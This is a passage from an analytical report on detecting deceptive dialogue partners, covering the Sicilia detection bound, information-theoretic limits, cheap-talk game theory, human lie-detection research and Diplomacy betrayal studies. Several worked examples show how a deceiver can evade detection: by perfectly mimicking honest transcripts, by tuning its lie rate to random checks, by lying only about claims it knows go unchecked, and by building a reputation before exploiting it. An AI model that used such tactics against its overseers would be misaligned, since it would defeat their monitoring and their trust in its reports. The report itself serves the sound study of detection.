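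Proposition 4.1 then compares the limit under old and new questions. If the deceiver is effective and the new questions reduce the overall task error of both guessers by at least α, where α is greater than ε, then with high probability the whole limit is no higher under the new questions than under the old ones, apart from a term that vanishes with more data.

Leaving out sampling error, there is a shorter argument than the one in the paper. The cooperation gap of o′ equals 2p × t(o′, N) − t(o′), so the limit in the theorem can take another form:

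p + t(o) + t(o′) − 2p × t(o′, N)

Better questions reduce each of the two overall task errors by at least α. Because the deceiver is effective, the error of o′ against liars falls by at most ε, which adds at most 2pε to the limit. So the limit falls by at least 2α − 2pε, which is positive. In effect, if the questions can't help against liars, any improvement must come from games with honest partners, and this widens the gap between the two kinds of game.

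The proposition's chance of failure includes the term 2 × exp(−m(α − ε)² / 2). For m = 23,000 games and an improvement α that exceeds ε by two percentage points, this term is about 2%. The proposition also requires both guessers and both ways of asking to be fixed before the test games are drawn, so it doesn't cover the games used for training.

Whether real deceivers are effective has to be tested empirically. In the guessing game, task error stayed stable against the automated deceiver, which is consistent with the definition of an effective deceiver but can't show that the deceiver meets it for every possible line of questioning.

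### The numerical value of the limit

Sicilia and colleagues don't give a numerical value for the limit. The calculations here and in the next subsection use their theorem and, where possible, their error rates, but are not in their paper.

The experiment had only one guesser, so the natural first step is to let o and o′ be the same. Sicilia and colleagues mention this option, and note that it may loosen the limit. The errors with liars then cancel, and what remains is:

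detection error ≤ p + 2(1 − p) × task error with honest partners

This limit can never be less than p, which is the error of a detector that calls every partner cooperative. With half the partners non-cooperative and a task error of 48.8% with honest partners, the limit is 0.5 + 0.488 = 0.988. The theorem guarantees only that the detector will be wrong in at most 98.8% of games, while a coin toss would be wrong in 50%.

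In the proof, the rule built from one guesser never flags anybody, because a guesser never disagrees with itself. The rule's actual error is p, and the rest of the bound comes from the triangle inequality.

The cancellation also undermines the claim that more harmful deceivers are easier to identify. With one guesser, the limit is the same whether liars make the guesser fail in 50% of games or in all of them. The harm they do affects the limit only if there is a second guesser that they harm less.

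With two guessers, the limit falls below p only under this condition:

p × [t(o′, N) − t(o, N)] > (1 − p) × [t(o, C) + t(o′, C)]

One guesser must resist lies that fool the other, and this advantage must outweigh the errors both make with honest partners. The table shows some possible pairs of guessers when half the partners are liars. In the first three rows, the second guesser has the error rates from the experiment.

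| First guesser: error with honest partners / liars | Second guesser: error with honest partners / liars | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 48.8% / 75.6% (the same guesser) | 48.8% / 75.6% | 0.988 |
| 48.8% / 0% | 48.8% / 75.6% | 0.610 |
| 0% / 0% | 48.8% / 75.6% | 0.366 |
| 10% / 20% | 10% / 90% | 0.250 |

In the second row, even a guesser that no lie could mislead doesn't bring the limit below 0.5, because both guessers still make too many mistakes with honest partners. The third row requires a guesser that always finds the object. If its partner reversed every answer, it would have to work out when to reverse them back, so it would already contain a lie detector. The last row is more plausible, since a deceiver who lies only about some subjects could produce it.

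The condition is much harder to meet when liars are rare. If 5% of partners are non-cooperative, the difference between the guessers' errors with liars must be more than 19 times the sum of their errors with honest partners. That difference can't exceed 100 percentage points, so the sum must be below about 5.3%. When liars are the majority, limiting the detector's error to below p isn't enough, because flagging everybody gives an error of only 1 − p.

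### When the limit falls but detection gets worse

Proposition 4.1 concerns an upper limit on the detection error. Even if that limit falls, the error can rise while staying below it, so detection can get worse even when every assumption of the proposition holds.

Suppose each game has a picture with 32 objects and allows five questions, and a liar answers in half the games. A liar picks another object at random and answers as if it were the secret one. Its only mistake is to say no when asked whether the secret object is in the picture. One questioner asks this, uses the other four questions to narrow the objects down to two, and picks one. Another uses all five questions to narrow them down to one. Both use the same guesser, which treats the answers as true.

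| | One test question, four task questions | Five task questions |
|---|---|---|
| Task error with honest partners | 50% | 0% |
| Task error with liars | 98.4% | 100% |
| Limit on detection error, with one guesser | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Error of the best possible detector | 0% | 50% |

Removing the test question changes task error with liars by only 1.6 points, so the liar is effective in the paper's sense. Overall task error falls from about 74% to 50%, and the limit halves. But the best detector goes from perfect to no better than chance, because without the test question the liar's dialogues have exactly the same distribution as honest ones.

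This is consistent with the experiment, in which task-first questioning reduced detection error. The proposition alone couldn't have predicted that reduction, which was a finding about the deceivers and networks tested.

### What Sicilia and colleagues use the theorem for

Sicilia and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They write that such limits interest them mainly for interpretation and for designing algorithms, so they regard looseness as "a non-issue". For a limit that is useful to compute, they suggest methods that depend more on the data at hand.

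This is a reasonable answer for designing rewards. Before the analysis, it was unclear whether rewarding a questioner for finding the object would help or hinder detection. The theorem gave the researchers a reason to test that reward by experiment. A loose limit can suggest a good experiment, but the evidence for the reward comes from the experiment.

The claim that deceivers reveal themselves is about actual detection error, and a limit of 0.988 on that error is compatible with no detection at all. The theorem supports the claim only if two guessers differ in the way the theorem requires, and the paper doesn't report whether its family of networks contains such a pair.

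Sicilia and colleagues also use the theorem to justify averaging the two rewards, describing the two strategies as complementary. The theorem only partly supports this, because it bounds detection error in terms of task error but not the reverse. A questioner could detect every liar and never find an object, which is consistent with the type reward's failure at the task in the experiment.

### Disagreement between guessers as a working detector

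The rule in the proof can have a lower error rate than the theorem's limit. In a game with many objects, liars may lead the two guessers to different wrong objects. If the guessers disagree in 70% of games with liars and 30% of games with honest partners, and half the partners are liars, the rule is wrong in 30% of games. If neither guesser ever finds the object when the partner lies, the rule's error rate is still 30%, but the theorem's limit is at least 50%. Liars can't lead the guessers to different wrong answers in a task with only two possible answers, because two wrong guessers must agree.

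The rule's miss rate and false-alarm rate always add up to one minus the difference between the two disagreement rates, here 0.3 + 0.3 = 1 − 0.4. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022), another paper Sicilia worked on, uses the same relationship for tasks with more than two answers.

Researchers already test whether new data differ from old data by training models to disagree. They keep one model fixed and train a second, the critic, to agree with it on the old data and disagree with it on the new data. If the two datasets are alike, the critic can't do both. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a test of this kind with several critics, each of which only has to disagree with the fixed model on the examples where the earlier critics still agreed with it. The test trains the critics on one part of the new data and measures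 their disagreement on the rest, so that they can't succeed by memorising examples.

The same method could work for dialogue. A developer would keep the trusting guesser fixed and train a critic to agree with it on dialogues known to be honest, but to disagree with it on dialogues with a new partner. The developer wouldn't need examples labelled as deceptive or the right answers to the new partner's games. But the method needs many dialogues from the same partner or group. It also detects any difference from the familiar dialogues, so an honest partner with an unusual way of talking could be flagged. There seems to be no published test of it on deceptive partners.

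A negative result would also be weak evidence that the partner is honest if the critic was trained with older methods, because it may fail to disagree only through poor training. Disagreement either happens or doesn't, which gives the training algorithm no gradual slope to follow, so developers replace it with a smoother quantity. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that two of the replacements in use are flawed, because a critic can optimise them perfectly and still fall short of the greatest possible difference in disagreement. The paper proposes a replacement without this flaw, which found a larger difference in almost 80% of the scenarios tested on image data.

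## When lies leave a trace and when they do not

A detector that works only from the conversation can't separate deceivers from honest partners unless the two groups produce different distributions of transcripts. A transcript is everything the listener sees and hears in one game, including the picture, its own questions and the answers. A distribution gives the probability of each possible transcript. A better-trained critic can find smaller differences between familiar and new dialogues, but better training doesn't help if the distributions are identical.

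The theorem of Sicilia and colleagues gives an upper bound on the error of a good detector. The size of the difference between the two distributions sets a lower bound on the error of any detector. The calculations in the worked examples below are original to this report.

### The lowest possible detection error

Suppose half of all partners are non-cooperative. Whatever happens inside a detector, it amounts to a list of transcripts that it flags. Its catch rate is one minus its miss rate, so with equal groups the formula for detection error becomes:

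detection error = ½ × [1 − (catch rate − false-alarm rate)]

The total variation distance between the two groups is the largest gap between catch rate and false-alarm rate that any list can achieve. This gives the floor:

lowest possible detection error = ½ × (1 − total variation distance)

The best list contains every transcript that deceivers produce more often than honest partners do. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' probabilities of producing each transcript. A distance of 0 means both groups produce every transcript equally often, so the best detector does no better than a coin toss. A distance of 1 means they have no transcripts in common, so a perfect detector is possible.

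If deceivers answer no to everything in 40% of games, honest partners do so in 10%, and the remaining dialogues are alike, the distance is 0.3. The best detector flags partners who always say no, and it is wrong in 35% of games. The trace is only a difference in frequency, since none of these dialogues needs to contain a contradiction or a statement the listener knows to be false.

When deceivers are rare, flagging a transcript requires stronger evidence. If 5% of partners are deceivers, flagging a transcript reduces errors only when a deceiver is more than 19 times as likely as an honest partner to produce it. A deceiver is only four times as likely to produce a row of noes, so the detector with the fewest errors would flag nobody.

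The distance also depends on the questions, because they determine which transcripts can occur. Asking more questions can increase the distance but never reduce it, since a detector can ignore the extra answers. Playing several games with the same partner also helps, unless the games are independent and the distance in each is zero.

### A deceiver who leaves no trace

A deceiver can reduce the distance to zero by picking a wrong object at random and answering truthfully about it. Suppose the picture contains four objects, including a table, and each is equally likely to be the secret one. The deceiver can describe the table only when another object is the secret, which happens in three quarters of games. In those games it picks the table one time in three, so it describes the table in ¾ × ⅓ = ¼ of all games, exactly as often as an honest partner does. The same calculation works for the other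 three objects, and for any number of objects.

Once the deceiver has chosen an object, it answers every question as an honest partner with that object would. The listener cannot detect the deception by choosing different questions or by adapting them to earlier answers. In the previous section's 32-object example, the liar could be detected because it denied that the secret object was in the picture, but this deceiver would say yes. The deceiver's transcripts have the same distribution as honest ones, so the lowest possible detection error is 50%.

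This perfect mimic also does as much harm as possible, because a listener who trusts it names the wrong object every time. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that deceivers reveal themselves by the damage they do.

A suspicious listener can't do much better. If half the partners are mimics, the object the answers describe is the right one in 50% of games, and each of the other three in about 17%. Trusting the answers remains the best policy until mimics make up more than three quarters of all partners. Below that level, mimics benefit because enough partners are honest to keep the listener trusting.

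A deceiver cannot perfectly mimic honest partners if one object is the secret more than half the time. Suppose the table is the secret in 70% of games. Honest partners describe it in those games, but the deceiver must avoid doing so and can describe it in at most the other 30%. The distance between honest and deceptive descriptions is therefore at least 0.4. If half the partners are deceivers, a detector that flags anyone who describes an object other than the table is wrong in 30% of games.

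Real deceivers would also find it harder than it sounds to answer for another object. The people who did this in the experiment may not have picked the object at random, and someone who usually chose a large object near the middle of the picture would leave a statistical trace over many games. A deceiver must also make the same kinds of mistakes as honest partners, at the same rate, because answering too accurately would set them apart.

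### What a redundant question buys

Other deceivers do leave a trace, but the listener may have to use up questions to see it. Suppose a picture contains the four objects below, and each is equally likely to be the secret one. With 0 for no and 1 for yes, their answer patterns are 000, 011, 101 and 110.

| Secret object | Is it red? | Is it a ball? | Is it on the left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube on the right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
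| Blue ball on the left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cube on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red ball on the right | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two questions identify the object. If the partner is honest, the answer to the third follows from the first two answers, and the number of yeses is always even.

A partner who negates every answer turns these patterns into 111, 100, 010 and 001, all of which have an odd number of yeses. After two answers, the listener can't tell this partner from an honest one, because all four possible pairs are equally common for both, but the listener can always tell after the third. The next table compares this partner with three others. In each row, half of all partners are deceivers of that type, and the listener knows which type to expect.

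| Deceiver | Answers when the secret is the blue ball | Lowest detection error after two questions | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negates every answer | 100 | 50% | 0% |
| Answers for another object at random | 000, 101 or 110 | 50% | 50% |
| Always says no | 000 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Always says yes | 111 | 12.5% | 0% |

The partner who answers for another object passes the check because its answers fit a real object. In this picture, it tells exactly two lies. The check detects any odd number of lies but misses any even number, much as a parity bit does with flipped bits in computing.

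A partner who always says no also passes, because three noes (000) describe the blue cube. The error rate for this partner is still low because an honest partner gives this pattern in only a quarter of games. After two noes, the third question adds no information.

A listener usually won't know which kind of deceiver to expect. If half the partners are deceivers and each is equally likely to be a contradictor, a random mimic or someone who always says no, the third question reduces the lowest possible error rate from 37.5% to 25%.

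Asking a redundant question to catch liars means giving up the information that another question could have provided. Three yes/no questions have eight possible answer patterns. The listener can use all eight to tell eight objects apart, but then an honest partner might give any of them. Or it can tell only four objects apart and use the other four patterns to catch liars. Each additional redundant question halves the share of random answerers who pass, but a different question could have halved the remaining candidates.

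Questions asked for the task may already provide some of this redundancy. The five questions in the guessing game are enough to distinguish 32 objects, but the pictures contained at most twenty. Questions can also overlap in meaning, as the ones about the cow did. This may partly explain why task-first questioning helped with detection, but Sicilia and colleagues don't measure redundancy, so the explanation is a guess.

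The check also relies on honest partners making few mistakes. If an honest partner made independent errors at the automated honest answerer's rate of 21.5%, it would give an odd number of yeses about 41% of the time, compared with about 59% for a contradictor with the same error rate. The lowest possible detection error would rise from 0% to 41%, and the listener would need many more redundant questions to tell the two apart.

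### Checking claims against outside evidence

Evidence from outside the conversation can expose even a perfect mimic. An engineer might have a sensor on the cable that her colleague is describing, and in a game a partner's own moves may show whether it told the truth. Suppose the listener can check a fraction q of the partner's claims, and a fraction r of the claims are lies. If the checks fall at random, each claim has a chance of qr of being a lie that the listener checks. Each claim therefore passes without exposing the partner with probability 1 − qr, and for n independent claims:

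chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − qr)^n

The table shows the result for ten claims when the listener can check one in ten.

| | Partner always lies (r = 1) | Partner lies 30% of the time (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of lies | 10 | 3 |
| Chance of exposure | 65% | 26% |
| Lowest detection error, if half the partners are deceivers | 17% | 37% |

The last row assumes that honest partners never fail a check and that the transcripts are otherwise alike, so the chance of exposure equals the total variation distance.

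A deceiver who lies less often hides better but also does less harm. Suppose each lie does the same harm, and the listener can undo all of it after exposing the deceiver. A deceiver who always lies then averages 3.5 lies that take effect, compared with 2.1 for one who lies 30% of the time. Constant lying is the better strategy in a conversation this short, despite the higher risk of exposure. Over a hundred claims, a constant liar would almost certainly be exposed, and the best strategy would be to lie about one claim in ten. In general, the best rate is 1/(qn), capped at 1, where q is the chance that a given lie is exposed and n is the number of claims.

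If the harm remains after exposure, a deceiver who lies less often only delays getting caught. In an open-ended conversation, it gets away with nine lies on average before the listener catches one, whether it tells them in a row or over several years.

But lies rarely do equal harm. A deceiver who needs only one lie at the decisive moment has a 10% chance of exposure, no matter how many true statements they also make. The listener could respond by checking the most important claims more often. Random checks matter because a deceiver who knows which claims the listener can check will lie only about the others, and the formula will no longer apply.

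Honest mistakes also make a failed check weaker evidence of deception. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being checked and honest partners are wrong about 5% of their claims. Over ten claims, about 5% of honest partners will fail at least one check. If 5% of all partners are deceivers, and deceivers lie 30% of the time, only about 22% of the partners who fail a check will be deceivers.

### Cheap talk

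The deceivers discussed so far follow fixed habits. Game theorists instead ask what a speaker would do if it anticipated the listener's response, and what the listener would do if it anticipated that. They look for an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that the receiver doesn't, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because the message has no direct effect on either side's payoff.

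Suppose a roofer knows how much work a roof needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every amount is equally likely. The owner wants to buy exactly that amount, but the roofer wants the owner to buy 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount bought and the amount it prefers. If the owner believed exact figures, the roofer would report 0.1 more than the roof needs. The owner would learn to subtract 0.1, the roofer would add more, and soon the owner would learn nothing from exact figures.

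The roofer can still credibly send a vaguer message, but with this bias he can convey at most whether the roof needs less or more than 0.3. The owner then buys the average for that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the roof needs exactly 0.3, the roofer wants the owner to buy 0.4, which is halfway between these amounts, so he doesn't mind which message he sends. If the roof needs less than 0.3, he prefers the smaller job, and if it needs more, he prefers the larger one, so he has no reason to lie.

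Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

The ranges get coarser as the interests diverge. In *Lecture 4*, slides for an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) derives the rule for examples like the roofer's. If the bias is b, each cutoff between ranges equals twice the previous cutoff, minus the one before that, plus 4b. With two ranges, the cutoff is ½ − 2b, so at a bias of 0.25 or more the roofer can't convey anything.

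The roofer doesn't deceive the owner in this equilibrium. The owner knows about the roofer's bias and interprets the message correctly, so the conflict of interest leaves him with less detail but no false belief. A listener who took the roofer's vagueness as a sign of deceit would be wrong.

Wolitzky also notes that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling equilibrium", in which the messages are unrelated to the facts and the receiver ignores them. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver does no better in any other equilibrium. A listener in the guessing game is in this position if it knows that its partner wants it to fail. The listener could reverse the answers of a habitual contradictor, but a deceiver who expected that would stop contradicting.

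In Sobel and Crawford's model, the receiver knows what the sender wants. A listener trying to detect a non-cooperative partner doesn't know the partner's type, meaning whether it is cooperative. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a pooling equilibrium as one in which all types of sender send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it. The receiver also learns nothing if all types choose at random among several signals with the same probabilities.

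The perfect mimic achieves the same effect with whole conversations. Its answers vary from game to game, but an honest partner gives the same answers just as often. Its strategy is also part of an equilibrium in the four-object game when fewer than half the partners are deceivers. The listener does best by trusting everybody, honest partners do best by telling the truth, and the mimic can't do better because it already makes the listener fail every time.

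Asking a partner directly whether it is honest doesn't help. If some reply earned more trust, a deceiver could give it as easily as an honest partner could.

A second informed partner can change this. Wolitzky gives a case in which two senders report to a receiver, who could justify taking the action both senders like least. The receiver takes that action whenever the reports disagree, so neither sender gains by lying alone. In the roofing example, an owner might ask two roofers and cancel the job if their reports differed. The argument doesn't rule out the roofers agreeing on a lie.

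### Giving lies a cost

A signal can separate two types of sender if one type finds it harder to send than the other. Sobel's main example is education. A degree can distinguish able workers from less able ones, even if it teaches them nothing useful, as long as less able workers find it harder to get. Similarly, a partner's messages can show whether it is cooperative only if a deceiver finds them harder to send than an honest partner does.

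Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. In the simplest version, telling the truth adds no cost, and the cost of lying rises at an increasing rate with the size of the lie. Kartik lists three possible sources of this cost: penalties after a random audit, the work of falsifying evidence, and a dislike of lying. The parameter k scales the cost, and k = 0 gives ordinary cheap talk.

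However small the penalty for lying, Kartik finds equilibria in which senders with low true values each make a different exaggerated claim, so the receiver can work out the true value. Senders with high values all make the highest possible claim, so the receiver can't fully tell them apart. When the penalty is small, even senders with the lowest values may make the highest claim.

A false statement can reveal the truth when the receiver expects the sender to exaggerate and corrects for it. A sender who told the truth would do worse, because the receiver would still correct for exaggeration and end up with too low an estimate. In this setting, a fact-checker would find a false statement in almost every message, even though the receiver isn't systematically deceived.

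In this model, full separation is impossible at any level of lying cost if telling the truth has the lowest lying cost for the sender with the highest value. Each sender has to exaggerate enough to stand out from those with slightly lower values, so some senders below the highest value already need to make the highest possible claim. As the lying cost rises, messages come close to the truth. As it falls towards zero, senders cluster at the highest claims, as in cheap talk. Kartik notes that the possibility of a credulous receiver can also act like a lying cost, because a claim exaggerated for a sceptical receiver might move a credulous one further than the sender wants.

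Random checks can make lying unprofitable, but the penalty may have to be large. If the listener checks one claim in ten, and a deceiver loses its gain from a lie when caught, the additional penalty must be more than nine times the gain for the deceiver to lose on average.

### Repeated play

A listener who meets the same partner again can punish a lie by refusing to believe anything the partner says afterwards. This threat can keep the partner honest if the listener eventually learns the truth and the partner cares enough about future conversations.

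*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) examines whether a decision-maker can credibly threaten to ignore an adviser who has lied. In its model, the two face a new, unrelated problem in each round and disagree about the best action in at least some cases. Under the F1F2 strategy, named after the saying "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on me," the decision-maker ignores all further advice once the adviser lies. But this also deprives the decision-maker of useful information, so after a lie both would prefer to make up and start again. An adviser who expects this has less to fear from lying.

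Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that no agreement safe from such renegotiation can give the decision-maker a result close to its best possible one. The adviser and decision-maker can usually still reach an efficient compromise. The adviser may tell the truth in return for the decision-maker sometimes acting in the adviser's interest. Alternatively, the adviser may exaggerate, and the decision-maker knowingly acts as if the claims were true in return for the information.

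Their main model assumes that both sides see each other's full strategy after every round. They argue that the results would essentially hold if both sides saw only the true state, the message and the action. If the listener never learns the truth, it can't identify lies and punish them, so repetition alone doesn't help.

Repetition also gives a deceiver a reason to be honest for a while. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust a second agent whose motives are uncertain. The second agent can become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations can then gain by exploiting that reputation.

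A record of accurate answers is evidence of good intentions only if a deceiver would have been less likely than an honest partner to produce it. If both would tell the truth for nine rounds, with deceivers waiting to lie until a more valuable tenth round, the first nine answers do not change the probability that the partner is a deceiver.

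## Verbal signs of deceit in human players

The deceivers in the previous section follow fixed strategies, but people have to make up their lies as they talk. The effort or nervousness might show in their wording even when every statement is plausible. Psychologists have looked for such signs for decades, mostly by asking volunteers to lie or tell the truth to strangers. More recently, researchers have studied players who choose to deceive each other in games.

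### Judging strangers

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. The judges didn't know the speakers and had no special training or equipment. They usually faced as many lies as truths, and they were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

This means the judge catches 47% of deceivers and wrongly flags 39% of honest partners. If 5% of partners are deceivers, a warning from the judge raises the probability that a particular partner is one from 5% to about 6%.

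People tell lies from truths slightly better than chance, and fairly consistently. Measured against the differences between judges, their average ability is about 0.40 standard deviations, which is larger than roughly 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later found that the best individual score, about 75%, was no higher than the best score that guessing would have produced. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

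Judges' small advantage over chance seems to come mostly from what they hear or read. They were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53% with sound alone, and 54% with both. In experiments that compared the media directly, judges with a written transcript did better than those with silent video, and not significantly worse than those who could hear the speaker. So people who have only text may lose little accuracy.

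Judges who had already seen or heard the speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. Unprepared lies were also somewhat easier to spot than prepared ones. Both findings come from controlled comparisons, and they suggest that a listener who talks to the same partner for an hour and asks questions the partner didn't expect may be slightly better at detecting lies.

### What liars do differently

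Judges might do badly because they look for the wrong signs or because there is little to see. DePaulo and colleagues addressed the second possibility in *Cues to deception* (2003), which combines 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues. Liars were less forthcoming than people telling the truth, gave less compelling accounts, seemed more tense and made a worse impression. Their stories also contained fewer unusual details and fewer ordinary imperfections, such as self-corrections. But many of the cues had only a weak link to deceit or no discernible one.

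The cues were stronger when speakers had a reason to succeed, especially when their self-image, rather than money, was at stake. This matters for experiments with paid volunteers, who may lie comfortably because a researcher told them to.

These results cover many groups of people and several kinds of lie, so they have a broader basis than a single experiment, but they may still be too optimistic. Each cue has only eight or nine estimates on average, and a small study will often find a statistically significant effect only if it overestimates that effect. If journals mostly publish significant effects, the average published estimate will be too high. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses data from this research and simulations to argue that publication bias, small numbers of estimates and low statistical power may have greatly inflated many of the reported effects.

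Computers can count words that a human judge would not notice. In *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?*, Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2015) combined 44 studies covering 79 linguistic cues. Liars used more words for negative emotions and distanced themselves more from the events they described. They also used fewer words about what they had seen, heard or felt, and referred less often to their own thinking. They did not express more uncertainty, contrary to a common belief. The overall effect was small and varied with the kind of event, the speaker's motivation and how much the speaker interacted with another person. A word list that works on written accounts of a holiday therefore needs retesting before use on players negotiating in a game.

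Listeners also rely on impressions that have little to do with honesty. Levine (2018), a communication researcher, notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which covers 66 behavioural cues in 153 samples, reports a correlation of 0.59 between seeming incompetent and being taken for a liar. A listener who treats incompetence as a sign of deceit will tend to accuse honest partners who are bad at the task and trust a saboteur who sounds competent.

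### Why listeners rarely suspect

Levine's truth-default theory holds that people believe so many lies because they normally take what they hear as true. Either the possibility of deceit doesn't occur to them, or they don't have enough evidence to conclude that somebody is deceiving them. This is usually sensible, since most people are honest most of the time and lie mainly when the truth would keep them from getting something they want. People generally uncover a lie because the liar confesses or because they already know something that contradicts the story.

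If listeners believe most of what they hear, their accuracy depends on how much of it is true. Bond and DePaulo estimate that judges would be right about 60% of the time when almost every statement is true, and about 48% of the time when almost every statement is a lie. The average accuracy of 54% therefore applies to laboratory studies, where lies and truths are usually equally common. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory, and considers what this even split implies.

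Other researchers agree that people believe most statements, but dispute that they do so by default. According to the "adaptive lie detector" account, people weigh whatever clues they have, and if those are weak, they rely on how often people lie in that kind of situation. They believe most statements because most statements are true. This account can more easily explain why people who are trained to spot lies, or who work where lying is common, sometimes lean towards disbelief.

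Bond and DePaulo prefer a third explanation, that people judge other people's lies more harshly than their own. People expect a liar to be tormented by guilt, and few speakers seem to be. They are also reluctant to call a statement a lie because that would make the speaker a liar. This reluctance should be strongest towards someone they are talking to, and the data are consistent with this. People judged about 65% of their conversation partner's messages to be true, whereas outside observers of a conversation judged about 56% to be true.

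It is less clear whether this trust makes people in the conversation less accurate. Across all the studies, they were right 52% of the time and the observers 54%, but experiments that compared the two directly found no significant difference. The disadvantage that Buller and Burgoon's group found in its interviews is therefore not a general rule.

Games where lying is part of the play are a harder test of all three explanations, because every player knows that others may lie, and accusing someone of lying carries little social risk.

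### Betrayal in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command the European powers on the eve of the First World War. Each season they negotiate, mostly in private pairs, and then submit written orders that take effect simultaneously. There are no dice and the larger force wins, so a player often needs another player's units to support an attack. Players therefore form alliances, but many later break them because winning alone carries more prestige than sharing a victory.

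Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 249 online games containing 145,000 messages. The orders show who helped and who attacked whom, so the researchers could define relationships without interpreting the messages:

- A friendly act is an order to support the other player's unit.
- A hostile act is an unambiguous attack, such as invading the other player's territory or supporting one of their enemies.
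- A friendship needs at least two consecutive friendly acts, returned by the other side, over at least three seasons. No more than five seasons may pass between two such acts.
- A betrayal is a friendship that ends with at least two hostile acts. The player who commits the first is the betrayer and the other is the victim.

Older friendships were less likely to end. Players who had helped each other for two seasons ended their friendship 35% of the time, compared with 23% for players who had done so for ten seasons or more. Niculae and colleagues therefore paired each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length from a similar stage of a game. They used only the messages sent before the last friendly act, while the victim was still helping the future betrayer.

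Software then measured about 16 features of the messages, including positive and negative sentiment, politeness, requests, and words about future plans such as "next" or "thereafter". The clearest differences depended on how close the betrayal was.

| Feature | Over the friendship as a whole | Just before the betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Betrayers are more positive than comparable players in lasting friendships | Betrayers become more positive still |
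| Politeness | Betrayers are slightly more polite than victims | Betrayers become less polite and victims more so |
| Planning words | Victims use more of them than betrayers | More planning by the victim is a warning sign |
| Requests | No difference reported | Victims make more of them |
| Sentences per message | Longer messages from a player point to eventual betrayal | Shorter ones from that player point to immediate betrayal |

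The evidence is strongest for positive sentiment, which differs between betrayers and comparable players with a p-value of 0.001. The p-value for planning words is 0.03, but with 16 or so features, about one would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. The p-value for politeness over the whole friendship is 0.09, which most researchers would not count as a finding.

The result for sentiment also contradicts the laboratory research, in which liars used more negative words. Niculae and colleagues suspect that betrayers overcompensate for what they are about to do. Betrayers may instead be pleasant because they need an ally to stay put for one more season, a practical reason that someone lying to an experimenter doesn't have. Either way, a detector that learned from laboratory data to treat negative words as a sign of lying would draw the wrong conclusion from them in the game.

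Some of the signs come from the victim, who isn't deceiving anybody. Niculae and colleagues suggest that the victim's planning and requests may strain the friendship. A player who keeps receiving demands may decide that the alliance is no longer worth having, so the victim's messages could help cause the betrayal. These messages would still be useful to a listener, who can read their own messages as well as their partner's, but they would not be a sign of deceit.

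The researchers tested how well these features predict betrayal by training a simple classifier on 663 seasons from friendships that ended in betrayal and 712 from friendships that lasted. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for chance. All the features it selected came from the potential betrayer. More positive sentiment and more sentences made it more likely to predict betrayal, while planning words, negative sentiment and connecting words such as "thus" or "rather" made it less likely to.

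A second classifier was trained to identify the season just before the last friendly act, using only friendships that lasted at least four seasons and ended in betrayal. Such seasons made up 14% of the total. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets caught, was 0.31, slightly better than the score of about 0.25 from flagging every season. In 39% of its false alarms, the last friendly act was at most two seasons away, so some of these warnings may have been early rather than wrong.

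Niculae and colleagues say that their classifier outperforms the human players, who were at chance, but the players never made the judgement that the classifier made. The researchers selected cases in which the victim was still helping the betrayer, which largely excludes players who saw the attack coming and stopped helping in time. The victims' failure follows from this selection, as the researchers acknowledge, and cannot be used to estimate how many betrayals other players saw coming.

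The researchers never put seasons from one game into both the training and test data, so the classifiers were tested on new games. They don't say whether the same people could appear in several games. They didn't test the signs outside Diplomacy, though they suggest trying them on disputes between Wikipedia editors. They don't expect high accuracy in any setting, arguing that betrayal would be rare if people could reliably foresee it. The game theory in the previous section supports this expectation, since a betrayer who knew that cheerfulness gave them away could be less cheerful.

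### Lies labelled by the players

A player can betray an ally without having said anything false, and can lie to an ally without ever attacking. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov et al., 2020) studied lies more directly by having Diplomacy players label messages during the game. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and receivers marked whether they believed it. Unlike the previous study, this one provides human judgements to compare with a machine's.

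*LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports the F1 scores below for finding lies in one test game from this collection. They cover the 915 messages that the winner sent or received.

| Judge | F1 score for lies |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.093 |
| The players who received the messages | 0.247 |
| A neural network trained on other labelled games | 0.318 |

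The score for random guessing implies that only about one message in twenty was a lie. If the share of lies that receivers caught equaled the share of their accusations that were right, both would be about 25%. The receivers therefore did much better than guessing, but they still believed most of the lies, and most of their accusations were probably wrong.

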